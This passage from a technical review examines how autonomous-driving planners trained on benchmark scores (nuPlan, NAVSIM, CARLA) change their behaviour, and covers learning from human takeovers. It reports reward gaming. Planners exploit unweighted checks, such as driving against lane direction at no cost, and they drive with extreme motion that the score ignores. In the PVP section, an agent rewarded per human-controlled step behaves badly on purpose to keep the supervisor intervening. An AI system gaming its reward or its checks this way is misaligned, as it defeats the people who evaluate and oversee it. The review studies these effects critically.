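Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL on nuPlan. The nuPlan score multiplies a set of pass-or-fail checks by a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. The best earlier purely learned planner had scored 89.6 and 82.7, respectively.

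Scenes in nuPlan last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Once it has finished, a reward based on progress gives it no reason to avoid a crash. Agents drove aggressively to make quick progress. Jaeger and colleagues therefore made one change to the reward, adding a constant bonus for every step without a serious fault.

They also trained a version whose reward combines progress, time to collision, speed and comfort with the same weights as nuPlan's score. With twice as much training data, it scored 93.9 and 93.1 in the two kinds of traffic, beating the best rule-based planner in both. In recorded traffic, the share of scenes without an at-fault collision didn't improve, going from 97.4% to 97.2%. The comfort score changed most, rising from 89.1 to 97.1.

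Copying a metric's weights into the reward can work on one simulator and fail on another. In early CARLA tests of this kind of reward, agents learned not to drive, because a stationary car gets full marks for speed, comfort and time to collision. In nuPlan, the car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, which makes it hard to avoid driving. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the tuned reward only to those who want the highest possible nuPlan score.

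### The rater score against displacement error

Waymo's 2025 driving competition seems to allow a direct comparison of two rewards. Poutine and AutoVLA both build on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small vision-language model, and both learn by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Poutine's reward is the rater feedback score, while AutoVLA's is based on displacement error. On the test set, Poutine's rater feedback score was 7.986 and AutoVLA's was 7.556.

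Xu and colleagues, who introduced the rater score, think Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning mainly because of the choice of reward. They conclude that it works particularly well when the reward matches the evaluation metric.

Poutine's results suggest that the reward explains little of its lead over AutoVLA. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) report in *Poutine* that their model scored 7.91 on the test set before reinforcement learning. Training on the rater score added about 0.08 points, so roughly four-fifths of the lead was there before that training. The model may have had little room to improve, since before reinforcement learning it scored 8.12 on the validation set, where the recorded drives score 8.13.

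The systems differ in several other ways:

| | Poutine | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Driving data besides Waymo's | 83 hours from Japan (CoVLA) | nuPlan and nuScenes |
| Output | Five points as text, joined by a smooth curve | A sequence from 2,048 standard movements |
| Explanations written by a larger model | About 240,000, for CoVLA and Waymo scenes | About 7,200 for Waymo scenes and 45,600 for nuPlan |
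| Reasoning during reinforcement learning | Left out | Included, with a penalty for excessive length |

Some of these differences mattered more than the reward. Poutine's validation score before reinforcement learning fell from 8.12 to 7.95 without the Japanese data, and to 7.94 without the written explanations. Either drop is about twice the gain from reinforcement learning on the test set. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, also trained their system to skip reasoning in simple situations, as well as to plan accurately.

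Displacement error provides another check. Waymo ranked the competition by the rater score and used the distance from the highest-rated trajectory as a secondary metric. If the rewards explained the difference between the two systems, AutoVLA should do comparatively well on distance. But Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NORD*, list a displacement error over three seconds of 1.21 metres for Poutine and 1.35 for AutoVLA. Poutine is better on both metrics, which suggests that it is simply the stronger planner. (The match with AutoVLA's reward isn't exact, because the highest-rated trajectory may differ from the recorded one.)

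Two other entries count against Waymo's explanation. HMVLM used no reinforcement learning and scored 7.736, more than AutoVLA. Rawal and colleagues' own planner, NORD, was trained on the rater score and reached 7.709, slightly less than HMVLM, though with much less data. A proper test would be to train one model twice from the same starting point, once on each reward.

### Training on NAVSIM's score

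Poutine, AutoVLA and NORD all use variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each scene the model proposes a group of plans, often eight, and the algorithm compares them with one another:

Advantage of a plan = (its reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Rawal and colleagues used the PDM score as the main reward on NAVSIM. Their planner, trained by imitation on a fairly small dataset, initially scored 76.66 out of 100. Standard GRPO raised this only to 77.18. They attribute the weak result to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to scenes where the plans hardly differ.

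For example, in an easy scene, seven plans score 0.96 and one scores 0.88 because it is a little slow. In a hard scene, four plans score 0.9 and the other four crash and score 0.

| Plan | Reward minus group mean | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Slow plan in the easy scene | −0.07 | −2.6 |
| Crash in the hard scene | −0.45 | −1.0 |

GRPO thus penalizes the slightly slow plan more heavily than each crash. The planner reached 85.62 with Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. Rawal and colleagues also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may have contributed to the improvement. Still, the improvement suggests that the same reward can be nearly useless or quite effective depending on the algorithm.

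Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) got worse results with NAVSIM's extended score in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They trained a planner on that score and tested it on difficult scenes, both real ones and synthetic ones that require the car to correct its course. The scores here run from 0 to 1, and the last three columns cover the real scenes.

| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Progress |
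|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO on the extended score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| PPO on the extended score | 0.589 | 0.415 | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.862 |
| GRPO on the best fixed weighted sum | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| PPO with constraints | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 |
| GRPO with constraints | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

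Training the planner on the extended score lowered that score. The planner made more progress but caused more collisions. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the way the score multiplies its safety checks. If one plan leaves the road and another leaves the road and also hits a car, both score 0, so training does not favour the first. If every plan in a group leaves the road, the planner learns nothing from that group. The test scenes are also harder than the training scenes, so part of the decline may be a failure to generalise.

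Replacing the product with a weighted sum gives partial credit, but someone has to choose the weights, and all four versions that Girgis and colleagues tried also ended below the starting point. Their alternative is to set a target for each safety check and let the algorithm adjust the weights:

Training signal = w₀ × driving quality − w₁ × collision − w₂ × off the road − w₃ × wrong direction

Driving quality is the part of the score that covers progress, comfort and similar aspects. Each of the other terms is 1 if the plan breaks that term's rule and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1. A rule's weight increases if more than 1% of plans break it, and falls again once the planner meets the target. In the best version, the algorithm standardises each term within the group before applying the weights, because otherwise a term that varies a lot can dominate regardless of its weight.

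Early in training, the weight for staying on the road was the largest. By around 2,500 steps, the planner stayed on the road more reliably but collided more often, and the weight for collisions rose sharply. The finished planner scored 0.774 on real scenes. It missed the 99% target on all three rules, but came closer than the starting model while making somewhat less progress. PPO with constraints did slightly better on synthetic scenes, so the benefit seems to come more from the constraints than from GRPO.

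CaRL's reward also multiplies its terms, yet CaRL trained well. One likely reason is that it collects its reward step by step. A car that crashes after 400 metres keeps the reward for those 400 metres, and a car that crashes after 500 gets more, so the reward rises as the agent improves, even if it still always crashes. A four-second plan on NAVSIM instead gets a single score, which is 0 if any safety check fails. Jaeger and colleagues also made sure that faults an agent can't avoid early in training, such as uncomfortable driving, reduce the reward without cancelling it.

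### Judging a planner by its own reward

Nearly all of these experiments evaluate the planner on the same quantity it was trained on, or a closely related one. A higher score means that the training method worked, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the new driving.

The few figures that the training didn't target are hard to interpret. In Girgis and colleagues' best run, the extended score rose from 0.651 to 0.774, but the average distance from the human driver's path also rose, from 2.5 to 3.4 metres. The planner may have found better paths than the human's, or it may have learned to satisfy NAVSIM's checks in ways that passengers would dislike. On nuPlan, the tuned version of CaRL scored 93.1 in reactive traffic, while a replay of the human drivers scored 80.3. This doesn't show that CaRL drives better than people, because the replay can't respond when the simulated traffic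 differs from the recording.

Poutine's reward has the closest connection to human opinion, but an improvement of 0.08 points means only that, by Waymo's formula, its plans came closer to paths that people had rated highly.

In CARLA, CaRL's comfort factor allows braking at up to 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. The corresponding nuPlan limit, which comes from recorded human driving, is about 4 m/s². Jaeger and colleagues chose wide limits so that the agent could comply with them, and they warn that the resulting driving might not be comfortable in a real car. The driving score wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't measure comfort.

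## What changes in behaviour when a planner is trained on its score

Researchers can test whether training on a score also improves the driving by measuring behaviour that the reward leaves out, before and after training. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven planners on NAVSIM and one on nuPlan, without training any models. For most planners, it compares two versions that the developers released, one trained to imitate human driving and one trained further on the benchmark score or something close to it.

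### Four steps from plan to score

Zhu and colleagues divide the scoring process into four steps:

Score = aggregation(subscore mapping(measurement(execution(plan))))

Suppose a plan has the car brake hard and then quickly return to speed. In the execution step, a simulated controller steers and brakes a simple car model along the plan, perhaps less sharply than planned. The measurement step computes quantities such as acceleration from the resulting motion. Subscore mapping converts these quantities into subscores. For example, braking at 2 m/s² and at 4 m/s² both pass the comfort check because the limit is 4.05 m/s². Aggregation uses the PDM formula to combine the subscores.

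Two quite different plans can get the same score. The formula may give no weight to the difference between them (omission), both plans may fall on the same side of a limit (thresholding), or the controller may smooth the difference away before the software measures anything.

### Driving against traffic at no cost

NAVSIM's first version checks whether a car keeps to the correct direction of travel, but gives the result zero weight in the PDM score. To test what this allows, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of plans in which one follows the centre line of the route and the other has the same speed profile but runs 1.75 or 3.5 metres to one side. Both plans had to avoid collisions, stay on the road, have the same time-to-collision and comfort scores, and make nearly the same progress.

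This gave 42 pairs of plans in 37 scenes. The shifted plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the lane direction, yet the mean difference in score within pairs was only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The small difference follows from the formula, but the test also shows that such plans exist on real road layouts. When the researchers made direction a multiplying term, as in NAVSIM's second version, the shifted plans scored 0.80 lower than their partners.

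Search can exploit this gap even without training. TOAD, one of the seven planners, keeps its neural network fixed and searches for a plan with a high predicted score as it drives. On difficult scenes, one round of search raised the top candidate's actual PDM score by 0.008, while its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's normal procedure, which adds penalties to the search, kept compliance at 0.93 even after ten rounds. Compliance rose slightly when the search objective included direction.

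### Motion within the comfort limits

Across all planners on the main NAVSIM test set, the comfort check failed in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14%. One of its six parts can't fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always recorded as zero.

A plan within the limits doesn't score higher for being gentler. DiffusionDrive v2 chooses among 800 candidate plans. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, candidates with different amounts of wobble tied for the highest PDM score, with an average of about 147 candidates in each tie. The peak sideways acceleration of tied plans ranged from about 1 to 6.3 m/s².

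Zhu and colleagues tested on nuPlan whether training leads a planner to use this freedom. They compared two versions of the planner Plan-R1, whose training reward includes a pass-or-fail comfort term. The planner replans ten times a second for 15 seconds in each scenario. The table gives the means over all scenarios.

| | Recorded traffic, before → after | Reactive traffic, before → after |
|---|---|---|
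| nuPlan score | 0.855 → 0.889 | 0.810 → 0.877 |
| Stays on the road | 0.942 → 0.984 | 0.948 → 0.981 |
| Comfort check | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.996 → 0.987 |
| Peak forward or backward jerk (m/s³) | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.85 → 1.05 |

Peak jerk rose by 18% and 24%, while the comfort check barely changed. This is the motion of the simulated car, so a passenger would be exposed to it. But the new peaks are about a quarter of the permitted 4.13 m/s³, and the trained planner left the road less often and kept to the speed limit better. Passengers might well accept the higher jerk in return for those improvements.

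### What the controller smooths away

ReCogDrive-2B is the smaller version of a planner built on a vision-language model. Training changed its plans much more than it changed the simulated car's motion. The average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² because the controller didn't follow the abrupt parts of the plan exactly.

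One of the study's measures of an abrupt plan is heading jitter:

Heading jitter = sum of |θ_next − 2θ + θ_previous|

Here θ is the direction of travel in each half-second step, in radians. A straight line or a steady curve has a jitter of 0. If a four-second plan alternates between two directions 0.1 radians (about 6°) apart, each of the six terms is 0.2 and the jitter is 1.2.

Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans of DiffusionDrive v2 by averaging each position with its neighbours. This removed 70 to 74% of the heading jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01. Training a planner on the score therefore barely rewards smooth plans, as long as the controller can handle rough ones.

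### Seven planners before and after

The table shows results on the main NAVSIM test set. Higher is better for the PDM score, direction and lane keeping, and lower is better for jitter and tracking error. Tracking error is the largest distance between the plan and the simulated drive. An asterisk marks a change that failed at least one of the study's statistical checks.

| Planner | PDM score | Direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter | Tracking error (m) |
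|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985* | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 |
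| NORD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75* |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.48 → 0.50* | 1.16 → 1.11 |
| TOAD (search only) | 0.948 → 0.949* | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.71 → 0.72 |

Both ReCogDrive models and DiffusionDrive scored better but did worse on all four other measures. Lane keeping fell for every planner except NORD. The other changes were more mixed. After training, Qwen-Drive's plans were slightly more jittery but easier for the controller to follow, and search made TOAD's plans smoother.

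The researchers chose these physical measures, and nobody rated the drives. A drop in lane keeping isn't always bad, as in the earlier example of passing a delivery van. Heading jitter matters to passengers only if the controller doesn't filter it out. Driving against the lane direction is harder to excuse, but the changes in that measure are about one percentage point.

NORD is the clearest counterexample. Its score rose more than any other planner's, and its direction compliance, lane keeping and heading jitter also improved. Zhu and colleagues point out that it had more room for improvement. Rawal and colleagues had deliberately trained the starting model on little data, so that it would learn mostly through reinforcement learning. The share of plans with no zero for collisions or for leaving the road rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among those plans, progress stayed about the same (0.846 before,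 0.847 after), and on average NORD drove slightly more slowly. Its gain came from reducing collisions and departures from the road, which nearly everyone would want.

Even after this training, NORD scored lower than every other planner had at the start. Perhaps its lane keeping would also have begun to worsen if its developers had raised the score further.

A second possible explanation is that NORD can't produce arbitrary plans. It builds each plan by joining half-second movements from a fixed list of 2,048, which Rawal and colleagues made by grouping similar segments of driving in their training data. This may prevent much of the wobble that other planners learned. Zhu and colleagues consider the fixed list a possible protection, but stress that only experiments that vary this constraint alone could confirm it.

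### Separating the reward from other changes

Several of these comparisons change more than the reward. DiffusionDrive v2 is a new version of the system, and GTRS-Dense learns to predict scores instead of learning from expert driving. Qwen-Drive's reward also includes closeness to the recorded human path. Testing one released model per stage doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

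Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, trained two planners of the ReCogDrive-2B design by imitation, using different random seeds, and then added a reinforcement learning stage with the PDM score as the reward. The average PDM score rose from 0.87 to 0.91, but NAVSIM's extended score fell from 0.87 to 0.81.

The extended score's second comfort measure, extended comfort, compares the motion from two successive plans where they overlap in time. The plans fail if, for example, their accelerations typically differ by more than 0.7 m/s². The pass rate fell from 87% to 25% after reinforcement learning. Passengers may find a car unsteady if its plans keep changing like this, though a controller could smooth some of the changes.

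Fu and colleagues also tested the released models:

| Planner | Extended comfort, before → after | Extended score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86% → 28% | 0.864 → 0.813 |
| Qwen-Drive | 64% → 20% | 0.858 → 0.820 |
| NORD | 82% → 80% | 0.763 → 0.845 |

Zhu and colleagues found a small rise in the extended score for ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.834 to 0.854, when they rescored its plans without the extended comfort check. So including or omitting a single check can determine whether training appears to have helped or harmed the planner.

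ReCogDrive generates each plan from random noise, so successive plans could differ by chance. Fu and colleagues tested this on one of their own trained planners. Using the same noise for every plan raised extended comfort by only 0.2 percentage points, and separately averaging four plans raised it by only 0.5, so most of the inconsistency comes from what the planner learned.

AutoVLA, which also builds its plans from a fixed set of movements, passes the extended comfort check 83% of the time after reinforcement learning. That fits the idea that a fixed set of movements protects a planner, but there is no figure from before that training.

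NORD became less robust to degraded camera images after reinforcement learning, another quality that the reward leaves out. When Fu and colleagues blurred or darkened the images, NORD's PDM score dropped by 0.6 points out of 100 more after training than before. Qwen-Drive's score dropped by 1.0 point less after training. Training therefore didn't consistently help or harm the qualities outside the score in either planner.

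Much of the gain in the PDM score was useful. In three comparisons of ReCogDrive-2B planners, Fu and colleagues found that 52 to 57% of the gain came from plans that no longer scored zero for crashing or leaving the road. The collision score barely changed, so nearly all of this improvement came from staying on the road.

Another way to isolate the reward's effect is to train the same planner on different parts of a score. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) did this with NAVSIM's extended score. With only the safety terms as reward, the planner scored 98.6 out of 100 on avoiding collisions but made little progress, and its extended score was 72.0. Adding progress to the reward raised the extended score to 82.4, and adding comfort raised it to 85.3.

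### Gains that reverse in closed loop

NAVSIM's main test is open-loop, so Zhu and colleagues also used WorldEngine, a closed-loop simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. The planner makes a new plan every half second for four seconds. The 288 scenes came from a set built around another planner's failures, and the other vehicles in them repeat their recorded movements.

The plans were executed in two ways. In playback, the simulator moves the car exactly along the plan. In the other, a controller steers a simple model of a car along the plan, as in NAVSIM. The scenes, the scoring and each planner's first plan were the same in both. The table gives PDM scores before and after training or, for TOAD, without and with search.

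| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NORD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

All five planners improved with the controller, but the two ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive did much worse with playback than before training. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

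Part of the difference for Qwen-Drive comes from how successive plans build on each other. Suppose the car is travelling at 5 m/s, and the plan is to reach 7 m/s after half a second and slow to 6 m/s after a full second. At half a second, playback sets the car's speed to 7 m/s and the planner makes a new plan, which rises to 9 m/s before slowing to 8 m/s. Every plan includes slowing down, but the car keeps accelerating because a new plan always replaces the old one before the car starts to slow.

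In this example, the second plan raises the intended speed at the one-second mark from 6 to 9 m/s. Zhu and colleagues measured such revisions for Qwen-Drive. After training, the revisions averaged +2.17 m/s per plan under playback but only +0.58 m/s with the controller. Before training, they were slightly negative in both conditions. In one scene the researchers chose to illustrate the failure, the trained planner accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. The untrained planner stopped, then drove on towards the same junction.

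A single plan doesn't produce this reversal. When the researchers had the trained Qwen-Drive carry out only its first plan, switching between playback and the controller changed the score by 0.005. The reversal seems to require repeated replanning, but the study doesn't identify which feature of the plans causes it.

Playback is WorldEngine's standard method, but a real car has a controller and can't always follow a plan exactly. The result with the controller is probably the better guide to real driving, and it favours the trained planners. The reversal still matters to a developer, because replacing only the controller could turn an improvement into a serious failure. Zhu and colleagues caution that their comparison covers only four-second scenes selected for difficulty, with traffic that doesn't react. In an earlier playback test with reactive traffic, the same three planners also got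 worse.

On NAVSIM's official test of difficult scenes, which uses rendered images but no continuous driving, the gains of those three planners disappeared. Their extended scores changed by between −0.008 and +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero, while NORD's rose by 0.079.

Gains can also carry over to another test. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a planner on PDM scores predicted by a separate model. In a closed-loop test, the planner's driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4.

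### Safety through extreme manoeuvres

A simulator can also let a policy achieve a good safety record through manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained policies in PufferDrive, a simulator in which a car can switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. They rewarded the policies for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The trained policies exceeded the limits of even aggressive human driving in more than a quarter of their steps, mostly through sudden changes in sideways acceleration.

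The researchers then trained new policies that could choose only actions within human limits, with one set of limits for aggressive driving and a tighter set for normal driving.

| Permitted motion | Reaches goal | Collides | Leaves road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 98.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Aggressive human driving | 96.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Normal human driving | 92.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The collision rate more than tripled under the aggressive limits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the limits reduced performance only slightly, since goal completion fell by only about two percentage points. Much of the unrestricted policies' good safety record apparently depended on motion that the researchers consider unacceptable to passengers.

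Robot arms can also complete tasks in unacceptable ways. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked simulated robots for problems such as excessive force and disturbing nearby objects. Among 15 policies with a success rate above 90% on tabletop tasks, between 18% and 28% of episodes were unsafe. The paper didn't compare robots before and after they were trained for success, so it doesn't show whether that training made them less safe.

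### A blind test on a real van

In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of ReCogDrive, from before and after reinforcement learning, on a full-size electric van. The main route was 144 metres long, with a left curve of about 55° and a speed limit of 4 m/s (about 14 km/h). Both versions used the same camera and controller. They drove one after the other in random order, and neither the safety driver nor the operator knew which was in control.

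The score was the share of the route covered before the first intervention, stall or timeout. The trained version got further into the curve in all six pairs, although neither version completed it. If the two were equally good, the trained version would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six pairs. On this curve, at least, the improvement in simulation carried over to a real vehicle with a controller. But the score was again a form of route completion, so the result doesn't show whether a passenger would have preferred the trained version's driving.

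## Experiments that keep the metric from the learner

Training on a score can change driving in ways the score doesn't measure, so some researchers leave the score out of training and give the agent another source of information about what people want. In learning from interventions, that source is a human supervisor's takeovers. Each takeover is evidence that the agent's intended action was bad and that the human's was better. The steps between takeovers are also informative, because the supervisor saw them and didn't intervene.

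Methods differ in how much of this they use. HG-DAgger (2019) copies the human's actions during takeovers and ignores what the agent did by itself. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) also imitates, giving extra weight to takeovers, but doesn't learn to avoid the actions the human overruled. HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization) learns high values for human actions and low values for overruled ones, but doesn't limit how extreme these values can become.

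### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng and colleagues designed Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) to use all of this information. The human supervisor holds down a button to take over. While the button is down, the car follows the human, but the agent keeps proposing actions in the background. The software stores the steps on which the agent drove in a novice buffer and the steps on which the human drove in a human buffer. For each step, the human buffer holds both the human's action and the agent's overruled proposal.

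A neural network then learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the policy learns to choose the action with the highest value. For situations in the human buffer, training minimises

Label loss = (Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)²

This pulls the value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the overruled action towards −1. By itself it would cover only situations in which somebody took over. A second loss, computed on both buffers, spreads the values to other situations:

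Spreading loss = (Q(s, a) − 0.99 × highest value available in the next situation)²

Ordinary value-based reinforcement learning uses the same rule but adds the reward for the current step. PVP leaves the reward out, so all the values come from the supervisor's labels.

Suppose a car drifts towards a parked van and the supervisor steers left. Steering left then gets a value of 1, and driving straight on gets −1. The action that led there, one step earlier, gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. An action one second (ten steps) earlier gets about 0.90, and one five seconds earlier gets about 0.61. The agent learns to prefer actions that lead to situations where a human has demonstrated what to do. The −1 mostly doesn't spread to earlier actions, because the rule uses only the value of the best action in the next situation, which is the human's.

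Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, and a few important examples can get lost among thousands of uneventful steps. Peng and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes forgot how to pull away at the start of a trip, even though the supervisor had shown them how several times. They therefore draw half of each training batch from each buffer.

### Rewarding the takeovers

A simpler design would give the agent a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each overruled one, then run ordinary reinforcement learning. But the algorithm can't use the −1 rewards, because it needs a record of the situation that followed each action, and the car never carried out the overruled ones. Trying them out could be dangerous.

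That leaves a reward of +1 for every step under human control. When Peng and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing useful, however much the human helped. It behaved badly all the time, which kept the human in control and the rewards coming. With a discount of 0.99 per step, permanent human control is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, while an agent that never needs correcting earns 0.

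This is reward hacking without a task metric. The designers had withheld success rate and route completion, but the number of human-controlled steps became a poor proxy in their place. Peng and colleagues describe the result in a few sentences and give no figures, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

PVP avoids the problem by fixing the value of a human action at 1, so that a hundred steps of human control are worth no more than one, and by assigning −1 to the action that provoked the takeover.

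### Results without the metric

Peng and colleagues compared PVP with the three other intervention methods and with standard reinforcement learning algorithms (including SAC and TD3) that received the simulator's reward. The table shows results from MetaDrive, where supervisors used a keyboard.

| Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Success rate | Crashes per test episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
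| SAC (reward) | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 387 |
| TD3 (reward) | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 318 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 56 | 0.045 | 1.98 | 116 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 52 | 0.465 | 1.46 | 226 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 130 | 0.139 | 1.65 | 143 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 77 | 0.857 | 0.90 | 354 |
| Human drivers | – | – | 0.97 | 0.39 | 348 |

PVP reached a success rate of 0.857 after 40,000 steps, or a little over an hour of driving, with the human in control 37% of the time. SAC, the best of the reward-trained baselines, reached 0.82 after a million steps. SAC's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.18 across runs, so the difference isn't good evidence that PVP produces a better final driver. PVP's advantage is that it reached a similar success rate in a twenty-fifth of the steps.

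PVP also had far fewer crashes during training than SAC, 77 against 2,760, mostly because it trained for less time. Per thousand steps, PVP had 1.9 crashes, SAC 2.8 and TD3 1.7. But the reward-trained agents probably crashed most often early on, and stopping them after an hour would have left them unable to drive.

In testing, the PVP agent crashed about twice as often as TD3. This may be partly because TD3 reached its destination less often and so met less traffic. Still, learning only from human corrections doesn't necessarily produce the safest driver. PVP also crashed more per test episode (1.31) with a gamepad than with a keyboard, even though its success rate was higher (0.92).

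In CARLA, PVP had a success rate of 0.73 and a route completion of 0.92 after 24,000 steps. IWR came second with 0.60 and 0.69. Two reward-trained baselines, PPO and TD3, never reached a destination even after a million steps. The comparison with these two baselines is weak, since CaRL later learned to drive well in CARLA using PPO and far more training. The PVP agent was also trained and tested in the same simulated town, so its scores may not carry over to new roads.

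Spreading the values was essential. When Peng and colleagues switched it off in MetaDrive, the success rate dropped to 0.22. In CARLA, it dropped to 0.33 both without the novice buffer and when the two buffers no longer contributed equally. The team ran each variant only once, but the drops are large compared with PVP's standard deviation between runs (0.04 in MetaDrive and 0.08 in CARLA).

### More return than the human drivers

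In the MetaDrive results, return also ranks the drivers differently from success and crash rates. SAC earned an average return of 387, compared with 348 for the human drivers, but the humans reached their destination more often and crashed about half as often. Hardly any passenger would consider SAC the better driver, despite its higher return.

The gap in return may partly reflect differences in route length, because the human figures appear to come from about 100 drives recorded as training data, while SAC drove on separate test roads. SAC's return also had a standard deviation of 35 across runs. However, SAC and PVP were given the same kind of test, and return and success rate also rank those two in opposite orders.

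### Adding the reward back

Peng and colleagues added the simulator's reward to PVP's spreading rule to test whether the reward contained useful information that the supervisor's corrections lacked. If it did, adding it should help PVP.

| | MetaDrive, no reward | MetaDrive, with reward | CARLA, no reward | CARLA, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.857 | 0.755 | 0.73 | 0.467 |
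| Route completion | – | – | 0.92 | 0.793 |
| Crashes per test episode | 0.90 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Crashes in training | 77 | 30 | – | – |
| Human-controlled steps | 14,600 | 12,800 | 6,600 | 4,400 |

Success fell in both simulators. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match human preferences. But in MetaDrive the agent with the reward crashed less in both training and testing, and the supervisors presumably wanted it to avoid crashes. Whether the reward made that agent worse depends on how many arrivals a passenger would give up to avoid a collision.

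The comparison also has two practical weaknesses. The team reports no repeated runs with the reward, so we don't know how much those figures would vary. The agents trained with the reward also had less human demonstration data to learn from, a third less in CARLA. Perhaps they drove better during training and needed fewer corrections, or the supervisor was less strict that day.

A more basic problem may be that the reward and the labels are on different scales. In MetaDrive, a car moving at 10 m/s earns about one point per step, so with a discount of 0.99, its future reward can add up to about 100 points. But PVP's labels pull the value of every human action towards 1. Unless the team rescaled the reward, the two parts of the training objective contradicted each other, and performance could have suffered even if the reward matched people's preferences perfectly.

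Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*. They adapted PVP to a setting in which a labeller reviews recordings and corrects at most 1% of the agent's actions, and tested it with and without a reward. In their main comparison, on seven Atari games, adding the reward raised the score in all seven when labels were scarce and in five when labels were more plentiful. But both versions did much worse than the team's own method, which the team blames on PVP's fixed values of +1 and −1, since these can't adapt to different rewards.

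These results are not a fairer test of withholding the reward. The labeller was a program that had learned from the same reward, so its labels agreed with the reward by design. The score in an Atari game is also much closer to the goal than return is in driving. The results do suggest that PVP's drop in MetaDrive and CARLA doesn't carry over to every task.

### Combining corrections with an imperfect reward

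The method that Jiang and colleagues propose, ICoPro, keeps the reward and uses human corrections to repair it. It replaces PVP's fixed labels with a *margin loss*:

Margin loss = highest of [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, corrected action)

The margin is 0.05 for every action except the corrected one, for which it is 0. The loss is zero once the corrected action's value exceeds all others by at least 0.05. If the next best action has a value of 80, the corrected action's value must be at least 80.05, and if the next best has 0.3, it must be at least 0.35. The correction therefore determines which action has the highest value but not the scale of the values, which the reward can set.

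Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the network learns only from the corrections collected so far, until it reproduces 98% of them. In the second, it learns from the reward while the margin loss continues to enforce the corrections. For situations without a correction, the second phase also uses the network's own recent choices as provisional labels, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

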